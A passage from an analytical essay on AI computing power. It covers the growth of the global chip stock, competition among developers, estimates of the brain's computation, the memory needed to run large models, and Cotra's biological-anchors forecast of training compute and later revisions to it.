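The stock has grown a great deal in 2026. It roughly tripled in 2025, so buyers must have added about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that growth rate, buyers would add about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, for a total of about 53 million by the end of December. This is an extrapolation, but recent shipments are consistent with it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom,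 which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter, double the quarter before. That is more than OpenAI's whole fleet nine months earlier.

OpenAI and Anthropic may soon account for much more of the world's compute. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, three times its 2025 budget, and Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of close to $40 billion by the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI gives a hypothetical example in which the two start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their stock every year while the world's triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

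### China's many developers and few chips

China adds many groups but relatively little compute. About 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up there, including chips made in China, compared with 72% in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and that this was about a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, only slightly more than OpenAI alone used. If six large developers shared these chips equally, each would have 330,000, or roughly half of SpaceXAI's fleet, and Chinese companies also need chips for purposes other than training language models. Some rent additional chips abroad, as Tencent reportedly does from Oracle.

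China's domestic chip production can't close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Money is also scarcer, since China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

Their models are much closer to the leaders' than their hardware is. In October 2026, the best model with downloadable weights on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability was GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, which matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. A group with modest compute can therefore follow closely, but it is harder to say whether it can lead, because a follower benefits from knowing what has already worked.

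### New money and scarce chips

A new developer with $10 billion to spend in one year could rent about 420,000 H100s at October's transaction price of $2.74 an hour. That is less than 1% of the stock likely to exist at the end of 2026. The effect on overall progress depends partly on whether those chips would have existed without the new developer and, if so, how they would have been used.

xAI is the best example of an entrant that brought new money. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and by September 2024 its Colossus 1 site had 100,000 H100-equivalents, which made it the largest AI data centre in the world according to Epoch AI. In February 2025 it released Grok 3, the first model known to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Established firms reacted to newcomers as well. In 2023 Google's leaders saw ChatGPT as a threat to the existence of its search business. Meta, which had fallen behind, spent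 $15 billion in 2025 in a deal to hire the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, and promised its laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute".

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the hyperscalers' capital expenditure has quadrupled since GPT-4's release. Rivalry doesn't explain all of this increase, because customers wanted more AI than the industry could supply. Even record spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand in April 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). A monopolist with the same customers would also have had good reason to build. Competition also pushes prices down, as in the price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, which leaves developers with less revenue to reinvest. There is strong evidence that rivals made Google and Meta move resources into frontier AI, but weaker evidence that the whole industry spends more than a monopolist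 would.

In the short run, a new entrant mostly competes for chips that others already want. Factories take time to expand, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how rising orders have strained the supply of advanced logic chips, memory and packaging (the step that joins them). Rents for graphics processors rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May, and Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

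Some of the chips an entrant gets would otherwise have gone to companies that aren't frontier developers. Those companies held more than half of the running chips at the end of 2025, and a well-funded group can outbid a company that wants chips for advertising. As the leading developers' share grows, more of the entrant's chips will have to come from them. After a year or two, higher prices and larger orders should also lead to more production, so the entrant's spending eventually increases the total supply.

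Those chips can stay in use after the plan they were bought for ends. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, by then about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the newer Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. If the entire sum were for Colossus 1, the price would be about $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent, twice the market rate. The true price is lower because the deal also covers chips in Colossus 2, but Epoch AI still suspects a large premium. Musk's entry therefore increased the compute available to one of his competitors.

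### Duplicated work and different ideas

Twice as much research seldom produces twice as much progress. Several teams try the same obvious idea, and those that finish second have added little. Economists who model growth represent this with an exponent, as Charles Jones (not the Jones of the overhang post) did in 1995:

rate of progress = θ × R^λ × A^φ

R is research input, which in AI means some combination of researchers and compute. A is the existing stock of ideas, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ determines whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. The exponent λ, which lies between 0 and 1, accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the input doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, an illustrative value, doubling the input raises the rate by 41%.

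An additional group therefore speeds progress much less now than in 2020. If λ is 0.5 and the groups are equal, each bringing its own staff and chips, a second group speeds progress by 41%, a sixth by about 10% and a thirteenth by 4%. An entrant that only takes chips from the others does not change the compute part of R, so it can speed progress only through its people and ideas.

The formula does not include how the input is divided, which can matter more than λ. Suppose five groups split a fixed total input R equally. If they all do the same work in secret, progress is only at one group's rate, (R/5)^λ. If they do entirely different work and share the results, their contributions add up to 5 × (R/5)^λ. A single pooled programme progresses at R^λ.

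| Five equal groups | Speed relative to pooling, λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Same work, nothing shared | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| One pooled programme | 1 | 1 |
| Different work, everything shared | 2.2 | 1.5 |

The bottom row is an upper bound, since the head of a pooled programme could also give teams different ideas to pursue. Real developers fall between the extremes. They keep most experiments secret, so they must often repeat one another's failures. But successes are harder to hide, so developers do not each have to rediscover everything. Google had a reasoning model within months of OpenAI's first, and in mid-2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

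There is also some evidence that rivals correct one another's mistakes. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5, its very large model of early 2025, worse at coding than a smaller Claude model from Anthropic, and saw this as a disaster. The comparison gave OpenAI a reason to doubt its emphasis on size that it could not have got from its own models alone. OpenAI then used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. He was inferring OpenAI's view from outside the company, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

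More groups do not guarantee more variety. The 2020 survey covered brain simulations, hand-built models of human reasoning and many other designs. Nearly all the leading developers in 2026 train large transformers on text and then reward them for correct answers. A thirteenth company doing the same would mostly duplicate existing work, while a small company with a different method could contribute more to progress than its share of the chips would suggest.

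### What pooling would buy

If the five best-supplied developers had combined their computing fleets at the end of 2025, the combined fleet would have been 3.5 times the size of OpenAI's. Training compute is growing 5-fold a year, so that increase equals a little over nine months of growth. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, training with 3.5 times the compute would lower a model's loss by about 6%. Pooling would provide this gain only once, and afterwards the programme's compute would grow only as fast as its budget and chip supply allowed.

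If the groups pooled their computing power, a single training run couldn't use all of it. Google's fleet is about three-quarters TPUs, roughly half of Anthropic's capacity is Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and OpenAI mainly uses Nvidia's. To combine them, engineers would have to make different kinds of chips in distant places work on one computation. In June 2025 the largest single site had only about 300,000 H100-equivalents, although the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months.

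Developers could also train much larger models without pooling their compute. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have repeated the largest known run, Grok 4, in a little over eight days. But about half of OpenAI's compute served users, and experiments have taken most of the rest. OpenAI chose how much compute to give the final training run, and it would have faced the same choice with a larger fleet.

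Pooling would probably help more by letting researchers see one another's failed experiments. Google tried pooling on a smaller scale when it merged its two laboratories in April 2023. That December the combined group announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, with more than twice the training compute of GPT-4. But by the time of the merger, Google knew from ChatGPT what to build. If OpenAI had been part of the same organisation in 2019, its researchers would have had to persuade managers who controlled far more chips and did not expect scaling to work.

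## Can chips that already exist run a general intelligence?

Running a finished model takes far less computation than training it, so existing chips might be able to run an AGI even if nobody can yet train one. Because no AGI exists to measure, most estimates start from the human brain, the only known system that does the full range of human intellectual work.

### From the retina to the whole brain

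In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs could do something similar, which gave him a conversion rate between nerve tissue and computing:

- One edge or motion detection: about 100 computer instructions
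- A million detections, ten times a second: 10⁹ instructions per second
- The whole brain, about 100,000 times the size of the retina: 10¹⁴ instructions per second

Moravec checked the result against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction, and because later programs played better chess with much less computation. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano remarked that a brain much smaller than an insect's is enough to beat any human player.

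Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose over the years. In the early 1970s, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he compared switching in the brain with switching in circuits and got 10¹² operations per second. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

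### Carlsmith's four methods

The most thorough study is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts to find out what computing speed would be enough for any cognitive task a brain can do. He compared the problem to planning a brick bridge with only one old bridge to study. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but a better design might need fewer.

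Carlsmith gave most weight to the mechanistic method, which counts signals between neurons. A neuron signals by firing an electrical pulse, or spike, which passes to other neurons through connections called synapses. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thought a typical neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes pass through synapses each second. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought learning would probably fit within the same range, and that slower chemical signals would add little.

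His summary for Open Philanthropy sets this beside the results of the other methods:

| Method | Basis | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes through synapses | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Functional, visual cortex | Networks that classify images | 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, retina | Networks that predict the retina's output | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ |
| Limit | Least energy needed to erase information, at the brain's 20 watts | At most about 7 × 10²¹ |
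| Communication | How fast the brain moves information around | From 10¹⁴ or less to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Moravec's starting point, in the retina row, is uncertain. The retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light, and networks that imitate its output more fully use at least 10,000 times as much computation as he assumed. But these networks may use much more than the job requires, so Carlsmith treated them as weak evidence.

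Joe Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's abilities, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. He stressed that neuroscientists do not agree on this. Published estimates run from 10¹² to 10²⁸, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. The highest figures are mostly for something other than matching the brain's abilities, which doesn't require reproducing its chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom, for example, estimated in 2008 that emulating a brain in biological detail would take 10¹⁸, 10²² or 10²⁵ FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail.

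### How many brains the world's chips would match

Buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, these chips can perform 2 × 10²² FLOP/s in total. The table divides that total by several estimates of one brain's computing power. The last column uses the November 2026 rental index of $3.11 per H100-hour.

| Estimate | FLOP/s per brain | Brains matched | Rent per brain-hour |
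|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of Carlsmith's range | 10¹³ | 2 billion | $0.03 |
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 200 million | $0.31 |
| Carlsmith's central estimate | 10¹⁵ | 20 million | $3.11 |
| Top of Carlsmith's range | 10¹⁷ | 200,000 | $311 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest | 10¹⁸ | 20,000 | $3,110 |

If the chips achieve only 40% of their rated speed, the central estimate falls to 8 million brains at about $7.80 an hour each, close to the US federal minimum wage. At the top of Carlsmith's range, an hour would cost nearly $800, and an AGI would pay for itself only in the best-paid work. Existing chips are therefore fast enough to run at least one AGI on almost any of these estimates. How many they could run, and whether anyone would want to, depends on how much computation it takes to match the brain, which is uncertain by a factor of 10,000.

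### The case for a single gaming card

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) argued for the low end. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, put a 75% probability on a single gaming PC of January 2023 being enough to run, at human speed, an AGI that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimate was for about three years after the method became widely known, when programmers had had time to make it efficient. The PC he had in mind contained Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that does 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

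Byrnes adapted Carlsmith's mechanistic method. He thought the brain had about 10¹⁴ synapses rather than 10¹⁵ and that one FLOP per spike was plenty, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He argued that even this was too high, because it is the computation needed to imitate neurons one at a time. A laptop needs far more computation to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying two numbers than to multiply them itself. Similarly, a programmer who understood the brain's learning method could write it directly for a chip. Byrnes guessed that this would reduce the computation by a factor of about 100, though he admitted that he was giving no justification for the number. He therefore called 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound.

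Old video games illustrate his point. The Super Nintendo console ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer needed a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster, to reproduce it perfectly, yet 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s played its games well enough. Exact imitation can therefore be very wasteful, but this example does not show how wasteful it would be for a brain, because engineers knew how the console worked and nobody understands the cortex nearly as well.

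Other forecasters expected AGI to need much more computing power. When Byrnes wrote, the median estimate among 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a human-level AGI five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes suspected they were assuming no important improvement in algorithms.

### Sparse brains and dense chips

A graphics processor reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies large, completely filled tables of numbers, called dense matrices. Each neuron in the brain connects to only a small fraction of its neighbours and is inactive most of the time, so a chip that copied this arrangement would spend most of its time multiplying by zero. Some of Byrnes's readers thought this ruled out the gaming card. If the matrices had ten entries for every real synapse, or 10¹⁵ in all, and the chip updated them 100 times a second, it would need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand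 times Byrnes's bound.

Byrnes replied that a programmer has no reason to copy this arrangement. The brain may represent an idea as a small set of active neurons in a very large pool, but a program could give the same idea a serial number. He also compared the brain with GPT-3. If a tenth of the cortex handles language and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, a thought uses about 3 × 10¹² FLOP on his bound. He estimated that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 uses 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, a tenth as much. The usual rule of six FLOP per parameter gives a figure closer to 10¹², which reduces GPT-3's advantage to a factor of about three. The comparison also assumes that a pass through GPT-3 achieves as much as a human thought, and GPT-3 was far from general intelligence.

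Language models have since become sparse in a way that existing chips handle well. Many leading designs divide most of the network into blocks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. The tables within each block are full, so the hardware still works efficiently. This weakens the claim that graphics processors cannot run sparse networks efficiently, though it doesn't settle how much computation a human-level system needs.

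### Memory and bandwidth

Carlsmith called his focus on FLOP/s a key limitation. A chip must also store the system's knowledge and fetch it fast enough, or its arithmetic units sit idle.

Estimates of the brain's memory differ even more than estimates of its speed. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes. Byrnes put the useful information at no more than about 10 gigabytes, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. He reasoned that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge a language model has, such as vocabulary and general facts, and that this knowledge compresses to about 10¹⁰ bits. Scaling up to the whole cortex gives 10¹¹ bits. As a check, storing 100 bits every second for 25 years gives about the same total.

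In June 2024 Byrnes raised the ceiling to about 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books nearly word for word. He kept his original probabilities. But an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so a system that needed 100 would not fit on the card.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes. If every H100-equivalent had the same, the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 could hold:

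| Memory per system | Separate systems |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabytes | 160 million |
| 100 gigabytes | 16 million |
| 100 terabytes | 16,000 |

If Moravec's figure is right, memory would be the limit long before speed. A single H100 has ten times the speed he thought a brain required, but one brain's synapses would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s.

Bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, is a separate limit. An RTX 4090 reads about a terabyte per second, so it could read 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second. Byrnes thought that was ample, partly because people seem to use only a little of what they know at any moment. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell disagreed. By Byrnes's account, Cannell objected that the more tightly a system compresses its knowledge, the more computation it needs to use it. The brain may spread its knowledge over so many synapses because that reduces the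 computation needed for thinking. Cannell estimated that training an AGI would require about 1,000 graphics processors because of memory.

Byrnes later accepted that a system may need much more capacity while it learns than its finished knowledge takes up, because it has to keep track of many possibilities that turn out to be wrong. Developers can train a large model and then compress it, which works for an AGI that has stopped learning. But a human worker keeps learning on the job, and an AGI that did so by changing its own parameters might need the larger size permanently.

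### What one copy of a 2026 model needs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, but the Chinese developer Moonshot AI does. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the model ranked first among models with downloadable weights, and 13th overall, on Agent Arena, which scores AI agents on real users' sessions. K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, is the same size, and engineers have described in detail what K3 needs to run.

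Running a model takes about two FLOP per active parameter for each token, or 2.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token for a model with about 105 billion active parameters. At ten tokens a second, which is faster than people talk, that comes to 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s. That rate is below the bottom of Carlsmith's range for a brain, and one H100 could in principle deliver several hundred times as much.

The model is expensive to run because it needs so much memory. Each token uses only 16 of the 896 experts in a layer, but different tokens use different experts, so all of them must stay loaded. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to AMD (2026), which fitted them onto eight of its MI355X chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, reports that the model barely fits on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips and needs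 at least 16 of the slightly older B200s.

Memory bandwidth limits the speed of a single conversation. AMD's breakdown of the weights implies that each of the eight chips must read about 27 gigabytes for every token. At 8 terabytes per second, they could produce at most about 290 tokens a second for one user. If arithmetic were the only limit, their rated speed would allow nearly 400,000. In practice, vLLM reached 118 tokens a second for one user on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It reached 370 with a small helper model that guesses the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass.

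Companies get around this by serving many users at once, since the chips can read a block of weights once and apply it to everyone's text. AMD's test configuration accepts up to 64 requests at a time. Four servers with eight H100s each have about as much memory as AMD's eight chips and would rent for about $100 an hour at the November index, or about $1.56 per user if 64 people shared them. On the same assumptions, 20 million H100s could hold 625,000 copies of the weights and carry on 40 million conversations at once. This estimate is rough because AMD did not publish speeds at that load and limited each request to about 16,000 tokens.

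Even if an AGI took up 100 terabytes, the 1,250 H100s that held it could run many copies at once, because all the copies would read the same parameters. Those chips could do enough arithmetic for 1,250 copies at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, which would bring the total for the world's chips back to 20 million copies. The earlier memory limit of 16,000 copies would apply only if each copy changed its own parameters as it learned.

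### General-purpose and specialised chips

Here, a general-purpose chip is one that can run a new AI system when someone loads the software. Graphics processors qualify, since Nvidia sold them for games long before anyone trained a large language model on them. Kimi K3 has an unusual design, but Moonshot AI tested it on Nvidia's H200 and on other vendors' general-purpose processors, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Engineers still had to write a lot of new low-level code to make it run fast.

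Moravec thought that a universal machine might use ten or more times the resources of one built for a single task. The gap was far larger for Deep Blue. Its chess chips did the work of a general computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, but the machine could run only 10⁹ instructions per second on any other task.

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium give up some of this flexibility by devoting most of their area to multiplying matrices. They can run almost any neural network but are poor at other programs. Google reported in 2017 that its first TPU ran the company's networks 15 to 30 times faster than the processors and graphics chips of the day. Nvidia began adding matrix units to its own data-centre chips the same year, which removed much of the TPU's advantage. Amazon now advertises 30% to 40% better performance per dollar for Trainium2 than for comparable rented graphics processors.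 That improvement is useful to a company spending several billion dollars on computing, but it is very small compared with the uncertainty about how much computation the brain performs.

Much larger gains are possible for a chip that runs only one model. In February 2026 the Canadian startup Taalas announced the HC1, which has the language model Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits. It doesn't fetch weights from separate memory, so it avoids the limit that slows Kimi K3. The chip produces up to 17,000 tokens a second for one user. According to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026), it is about ten times faster than a chip from Cerebras, another AI chipmaker, uses a tenth of the power and costs a twentieth as much to build. The newsletter article *Taalas HC1* puts the cost at $0.0075 per million tokens, against the $0.10 that Cerebras charges for the same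 model.

The model built into Taalas's chip, Llama 3.1 8B, was already 19 months old when the company announced the chip, and it is tiny by current standards. Taalas also had to compress the model's parameters to 3 and 6 bits each (Willison, 2026, *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*). Owners can adjust the model slightly with small add-on networks, but they cannot replace it. Taalas has only simulated a version of the much larger DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, spread over many chips and running at about 12,000 tokens a second. Chips of this kind could make an AGI much cheaper to run after somebody has built one, but they cannot contribute to a hardware overhang because nobody can load a new system onto them.

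Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's layout by putting memory next to the circuits that compute. A 2022 graphics processor could do about 1,000 low-precision operations in the time it took to fetch one byte from memory, while in a brain the ratio is close to one. The largest neuromorphic machine Intel has announced, Hala Point (2024), combines 1,152 chips, has up to 128 billion artificial synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts. About 780 of these machines would have as many synapses as a brain and would draw up to 2 megawatts, compared with the brain's 20 watts. If Cannell is right that sparse networks make thinking efficient, this hardware could eventually have a large advantage. But the leading developers train models to suit matrix hardware, and neuromorphic chips offer little advantage in running them.

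### The missing software

In the early 1970s, AI researchers were using computers that did about a million operations per second. John McCarthy, a founder of the field and Hans Moravec's adviser, thought existing machines were fast enough and that AI needed only theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought the computers were far too slow, and in 1998 he predicted that machines with the power of a human brain would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

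Moravec was right about the hardware. The gaming card in Jones's 2020 calculation did 1.25 × 10¹⁴ low-precision operations per second and cost about $1,000. Nobody can yet run an AGI on one. Either Moravec's figure for the brain was too low, or the cards are fast enough and the right program is missing. Progress so far rules out neither explanation. Kimi K3 can write faster than any human with less arithmetic than Carlsmith's lowest estimate, which suggests that speed is not its limitation. But a system that matched people at everything might need a much larger network, or have to process far more text before each answer.

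Byrnes's main reason for doubt was that researchers might miss an important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with brute force, so that the first AGI would need much more computing power than a brain. If it took 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a thousand times Carlsmith's central estimate, the chips sold by the end of 2025 could still run about 20,000 copies, at roughly $3,000 an hour each. That price would fall to about $3 after five years if the cost of a fixed AI workload kept falling fourfold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate.

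## Is there enough computing power to train one?

Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, because training must work through the whole dataset, while a finished copy handles only what its user gives it. Learning from a token takes only about three times as much computation as writing one, but the computation used to train GPT-3 could have run one finished copy for 2,900 years at ten tokens a second, producing about 900 billion tokens. The world could therefore have enough chips to run millions of AGIs but not enough to train the first one.

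### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known estimate of how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020 comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She defined transformative AI (TAI) as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she described this as making economic growth ten times faster. Because the definition is based on AI's effects, a system could meet it without matching people at everything.

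The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, but it is unclear what counts as training it. Cotra worked out several answers, which she called anchors.

The lifetime anchor counts the computation in one person's brain from birth to about age 32. That is 10⁹ seconds at Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra thought this far too low for a machine. GPT-3 had trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had trained for 10,000 lifetimes. Evolution may also give babies a head start. Cotra therefore multiplied the estimate by 1,000, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary, to get 10²⁷ FLOP.

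She put most weight on three neural-network anchors, which use a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model does per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second (three or four words, for a language model). Cotra set F at 10¹⁶, ten times the brain's speed. P is the number of parameters, which she put at 3 × 10¹⁴ by assuming the same ratio of parameters to computation as in existing networks. K·P^α, with α at about 0.8, is the number of data points such a model needs, roughly 22 trillion.

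H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word and could be years for a skill like learning a new profession. Cotra called this her biggest source of uncertainty and split the possible horizon lengths into short, medium and long ranges. With a short horizon of 32 seconds, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 32 × 2.2 × 10¹³, or about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. She used probability distributions instead of single values, and her median for this anchor was 10³¹ FLOP.

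The genome anchor still assumes the brain's speed and a horizon of years, but it gives the model only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of information in human DNA. The idea is that evolution searched over compact genomes that grow into large brains, and researchers might do the same. Cotra was sceptical because a mouse's genome is about as long as a human's. The same reasoning also implied that a model that picks up new video games within an hour would have cost only about $2 million to train, but researchers had tried to build one and failed.

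The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Tiny animals account for most of it. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ creatures were alive at any given time over 10¹⁶ seconds, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's, which performs 10⁴ FLOP/s. Multiplying these figures gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

| Anchor | Time before feedback | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
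|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | not specified | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | not specified | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor | – | – | 10% |

The lifetime figure rose from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ because Cotra ruled out anything below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and gave less weight to everything from there up to 10²⁷. If so little computation were enough, she argued, some company would already have built the model and profited from it. In 2020 that argument was weaker than it looked, because Google could afford to build a model like GPT-3 and hadn't. But developers have since trained many models in that range, and none was transformative.

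Cotra set the weights by judgement. She regarded the long-horizon anchor as the cautious default and thought there was an 80% chance that the compute it implied, or less, would be enough. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected researchers to find ways to get feedback sooner, perhaps by breaking a long task into parts or having people rate the early steps.

### How her other assumptions turned out

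To estimate when there would be enough compute, Cotra had to forecast how fast methods would improve, how fast computing would get cheaper and how much somebody would spend. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) sets out her assumptions. She assumed that the compute needed would halve every two to three years, and the price of compute every two and a half. Spending on the largest run would climb quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the world's largest economy, a cap she based on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. She estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and a 47% chance before 2050.

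| Input | Cotra's assumption | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most expensive run in 2025 | $1 billion | About $700 million (Grok 4, at $2 per chip-hour) |
| Yearly growth in that cost after 2025 | 1.4× | 2× since 2023, 3.5× on the longer trend |
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1.2 × 10¹⁸, at late-2026 prices |
| Yearly growth in FLOP per dollar | 1.3× | 1.5× |
| Yearly algorithmic progress | 1.3× to 1.4× | 3×, with some estimates near 6× |

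Multiplying her first and third rows gives a largest training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Grok 4's training run, the largest known that year, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Few people expected this much spending. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called $1 billion in 2025 too high. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's figures with answers from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median superforecaster in that tournament expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, released two months after that deadline, cost $400 million to train.

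The cap is untested. The United States produces about $30 trillion a year, so a cap of 1% would allow $300 billion for a single run, over 400 times the cost of Grok 4. On Cotra's assumptions, spending would reach the cap in the early 2040s.

Cotra's serious error was in algorithmic progress, the input she said she had studied least. She relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown about AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, researchers could match AlexNet's performance with 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra then assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because nobody could optimise directly for a task that no machine had yet done. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) argues that AlexNet was a poor guide because researchers had already made most of the simple improvements there, while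 methods for the hardest tasks still had much room to improve.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. It takes the medium-horizon anchor, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, and asks when a run would reach it:

- On Cotra's assumptions, the largest run of 2025 has 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and methods are four times better than in 2020. That is worth 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2020 terms, 19 million times too little. At her combined growth of about 2.5× a year, the gap closes in 18 years, in 2043.
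- On the record, Grok 4 has 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and five years of 3× progress make methods 243 times better. That is worth 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 250,000 times too little. At 10.7× a year, the rate Astral Codex Ten takes from Epoch AI's data, the gap closes in about five years, in 2030.

Cotra's median was around 2050, later than 2043, because she also gave weight to more demanding anchors and because the spending cap eventually slows growth. The 2030 date assumes budgets keep growing as they have.

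### Published reassessments

Cotra shortened her forecast timeline before most of this evidence was available. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, come to see short-horizon training as more promising, and seen faster progress than she expected.

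In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended her model to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median ten years earlier, to 2043. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) put newer data into Davidson's model. The original version gave a date of around 2040 for AI able to do essentially all economic tasks. Faster growth in compute and algorithms moved that to late 2034. Crox also guessed that the systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which moved the date to 2028. After allowing for slower growth in spending, he arrived at an average of 2030. Several years of the shift from 2040 to 2030 therefore depend on the 2.5% guess, which has little evidence behind it. His most aggressive scenario had full automation in 2026, and less than a month of that year remains.

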